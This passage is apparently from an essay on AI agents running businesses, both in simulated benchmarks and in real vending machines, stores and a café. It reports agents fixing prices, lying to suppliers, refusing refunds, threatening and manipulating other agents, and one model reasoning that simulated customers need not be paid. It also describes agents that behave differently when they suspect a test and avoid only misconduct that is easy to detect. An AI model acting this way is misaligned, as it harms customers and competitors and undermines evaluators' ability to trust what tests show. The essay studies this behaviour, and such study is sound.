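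A simple calculation shows when such an agreement should hold. Suppose that the three sellers share the customers equally when their prices are equal, and that a seller who undercuts the others gets every customer for one day. For each bottle that the three sell in total, a seller who keeps the agreement earns a third of 65 cents, or about 22 cents. A seller who undercuts earns 64 cents. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, keeping the agreement pays when

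$$\frac{0.65}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ge 0.64,$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. The condition holds if $\gamma$ is at least 0.66. A seller with any interest in next month's profit easily meets it. With ten sellers the threshold rises to about 0.90 a day, which still requires very little patience.

Sol's undercutting could make sense because the punishment was mild, with Opus 5 only matching the price. If all three sellers had then stayed at $2.14, each would have lost a third of a cent for every bottle the three sold combined, and Sol's losses would have taken about 127 days to cancel its gain from a single day. The fixed end date weakens the agreement further, since nobody can punish a seller who cheats on the last day.

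Keppo and co-authors tested the link between patience and collusion in a 2026 experiment with language models as sellers. Patient sellers kept prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, so a bottle with a competitive price of $1.50 would cost $1.83. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same research found weaker collusion when sellers differ as much as they usually do in practice. Real shoppers may therefore face a smaller increase, unless most sellers use the same few models to set prices.

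The fishing company's label doesn't protect shoppers from price-fixing. A cartel can sell good fish with accurate labels, and its customers may keep coming back because every other seller charges the same. A seller with a low discount rate can therefore offer customers better quality but charge them more.

Patience can't be the whole explanation for cartels in the Arena, though. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. Opus 5.5, with the same instructions and the same one-year game length, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Anthropic may have trained the newer model specifically against price-fixing, or the change may have come from something broader in its training.

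Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even as a share of emails, its attempts to coordinate prices were more than twice as common.

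Fable 5 also planned to lock in a competitor the way a business locks in customers, by supplying it with goods to make it dependent and dictate the competitor's prices.

### Lies in 2,583 emails

To measure how common this behaviour is, Li and colleagues examined all 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 Arena games involving 13 different models. They called an email misaligned if it contained a threat, an attempt to coordinate prices or divide customers, manipulation, or a false factual claim. They didn't count ordinary price cuts, or pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum, as misaligned.

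A language model first sorted the emails without being told which models had written them. A program then compared factual claims, such as prices or stock levels, with the simulation's records. Finally, another language model checked the sender's reasoning for signs of intent to deceive.

About 325 of the emails, or 12.6 percent, were classified as misaligned. Every game had at least one, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one. False claims were much more common than collusion. When models from two other companies repeated the classification, the results showed a similar pattern. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

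Agents running low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned email. For an agent that normally misbehaved in 12.6 percent of its emails, that would raise the rate to about 18.5 percent. Agents replying to a misaligned email had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one themselves.

The link between low stock and deception resembles the higher injury rates at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts. In both cases, people or agents under immediate pressure behaved worse although their long-run objective hadn't changed. But an agent with an empty machine also has more reason to write about stock and deliveries, which gives it more chances to say something false about them. Li and colleagues do not claim that low stock causes deception.

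There was no evidence that stronger models exploited weaker ones, and a model's earnings rank didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Earnings over a simulated year are a reasonable measure of planning ability in this setting, so the result counts equally against the hope that better planners will discover that honesty is profitable and the fear that they will deceive more. With only 13 models, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate link in either direction.

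The emails also went to competitors, whose goodwill the agent may not need, so the emails don't show whether agents would be as careless with customers who could go elsewhere.

### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The agents may also behave differently because the people they deal with are simulated. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5's reasoning about a payment to a customer: "I could reasonably skip [paying] it since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This reason doesn't depend on the time left in the year or on later sales. A model that reasons this way might treat a real customer well, and its refusal to pay a simulated one would then be poor evidence of how it would run a real shop.

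Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in a conference talk that an evaluator can't tell whether a simulated business shows how an agent would treat a real customer or only how it acts when it believes nobody can suffer, according to a summary by the conference's organizer, AI Engineer (2026). Petersson also cited Anthropic's reports that models change their behaviour when they recognize a simulation.

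An agent might cheat more in a simulation because cheating there harms nobody, or less because it expects the testers to be watching. Fable 5 gave some evidence of both. It lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that would be easy to detect, regardless of the harm it does. If that is right, the model treats honesty much as the fish seller does when it weighs the chance that shoppers will notice a swap. Alternatively, its training might have contained clearer lessons about fraud than about price agreements.

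Suspicion can also make an agent worse at business. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the test's published description warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If agents pay more refunds after learning that refused customers won't return, they are calculating the effect on future sales. If they stop paying refunds as the end date approaches, their objective doesn't extend past that date. If they pay refunds regardless of the end date or whether customers will return, they are probably following a norm. An agent could still recognize the test and work out what the researchers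 wanted to see, so some of the evidence has to come from real shops.

### Shops with real customers

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers could message them on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic hosted one such shop and told its agent, Claudius, that it could sell more than ordinary snacks. Coworkers resemble the buyers in Klein and Leffler's model because they would all quickly hear if the shop cheated one of them.

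Excessive generosity was a bigger problem in at least one of these businesses. Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). No plausible discount rate justifies giving everything away, so the agent had probably carried over a habit of pleasing whoever was talking to it. In a shop, that habit can look like care for customers until the business runs out of money.

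*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs moved from vending machines to whole stores and cafés within about a year. The results have varied. By September 2026, its San Francisco store was losing money fast, and a visitor found no customers and nothing useful for sale. Without customers, the store can't be used to test whether its AI manager values their trust.

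Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real businesses but ran them for only 77 hours. Its December 2026 results cover 15 online businesses that three AI models started with $1,000 each. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of $203, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256.

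Astra did best largely by spending little. The test lasted 77 hours, so an advertisement that takes two weeks to bring in a customer would count only as a loss. This favors agents that don't invest in future business. Agents had to offer easy refunds, so the test can't show whether they would have chosen to do so to gain later business.

Cafés would be a more useful place to study whether AI agents plan for the long term, because they depend on both regular customers and human staff. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, which is too short a time for any harm from overworking the staff to appear. To judge how Mona treats its workers, researchers would need at least a year of records on shifts, pay and departures, as well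 as the agent's reasoning when it scheduled shifts.
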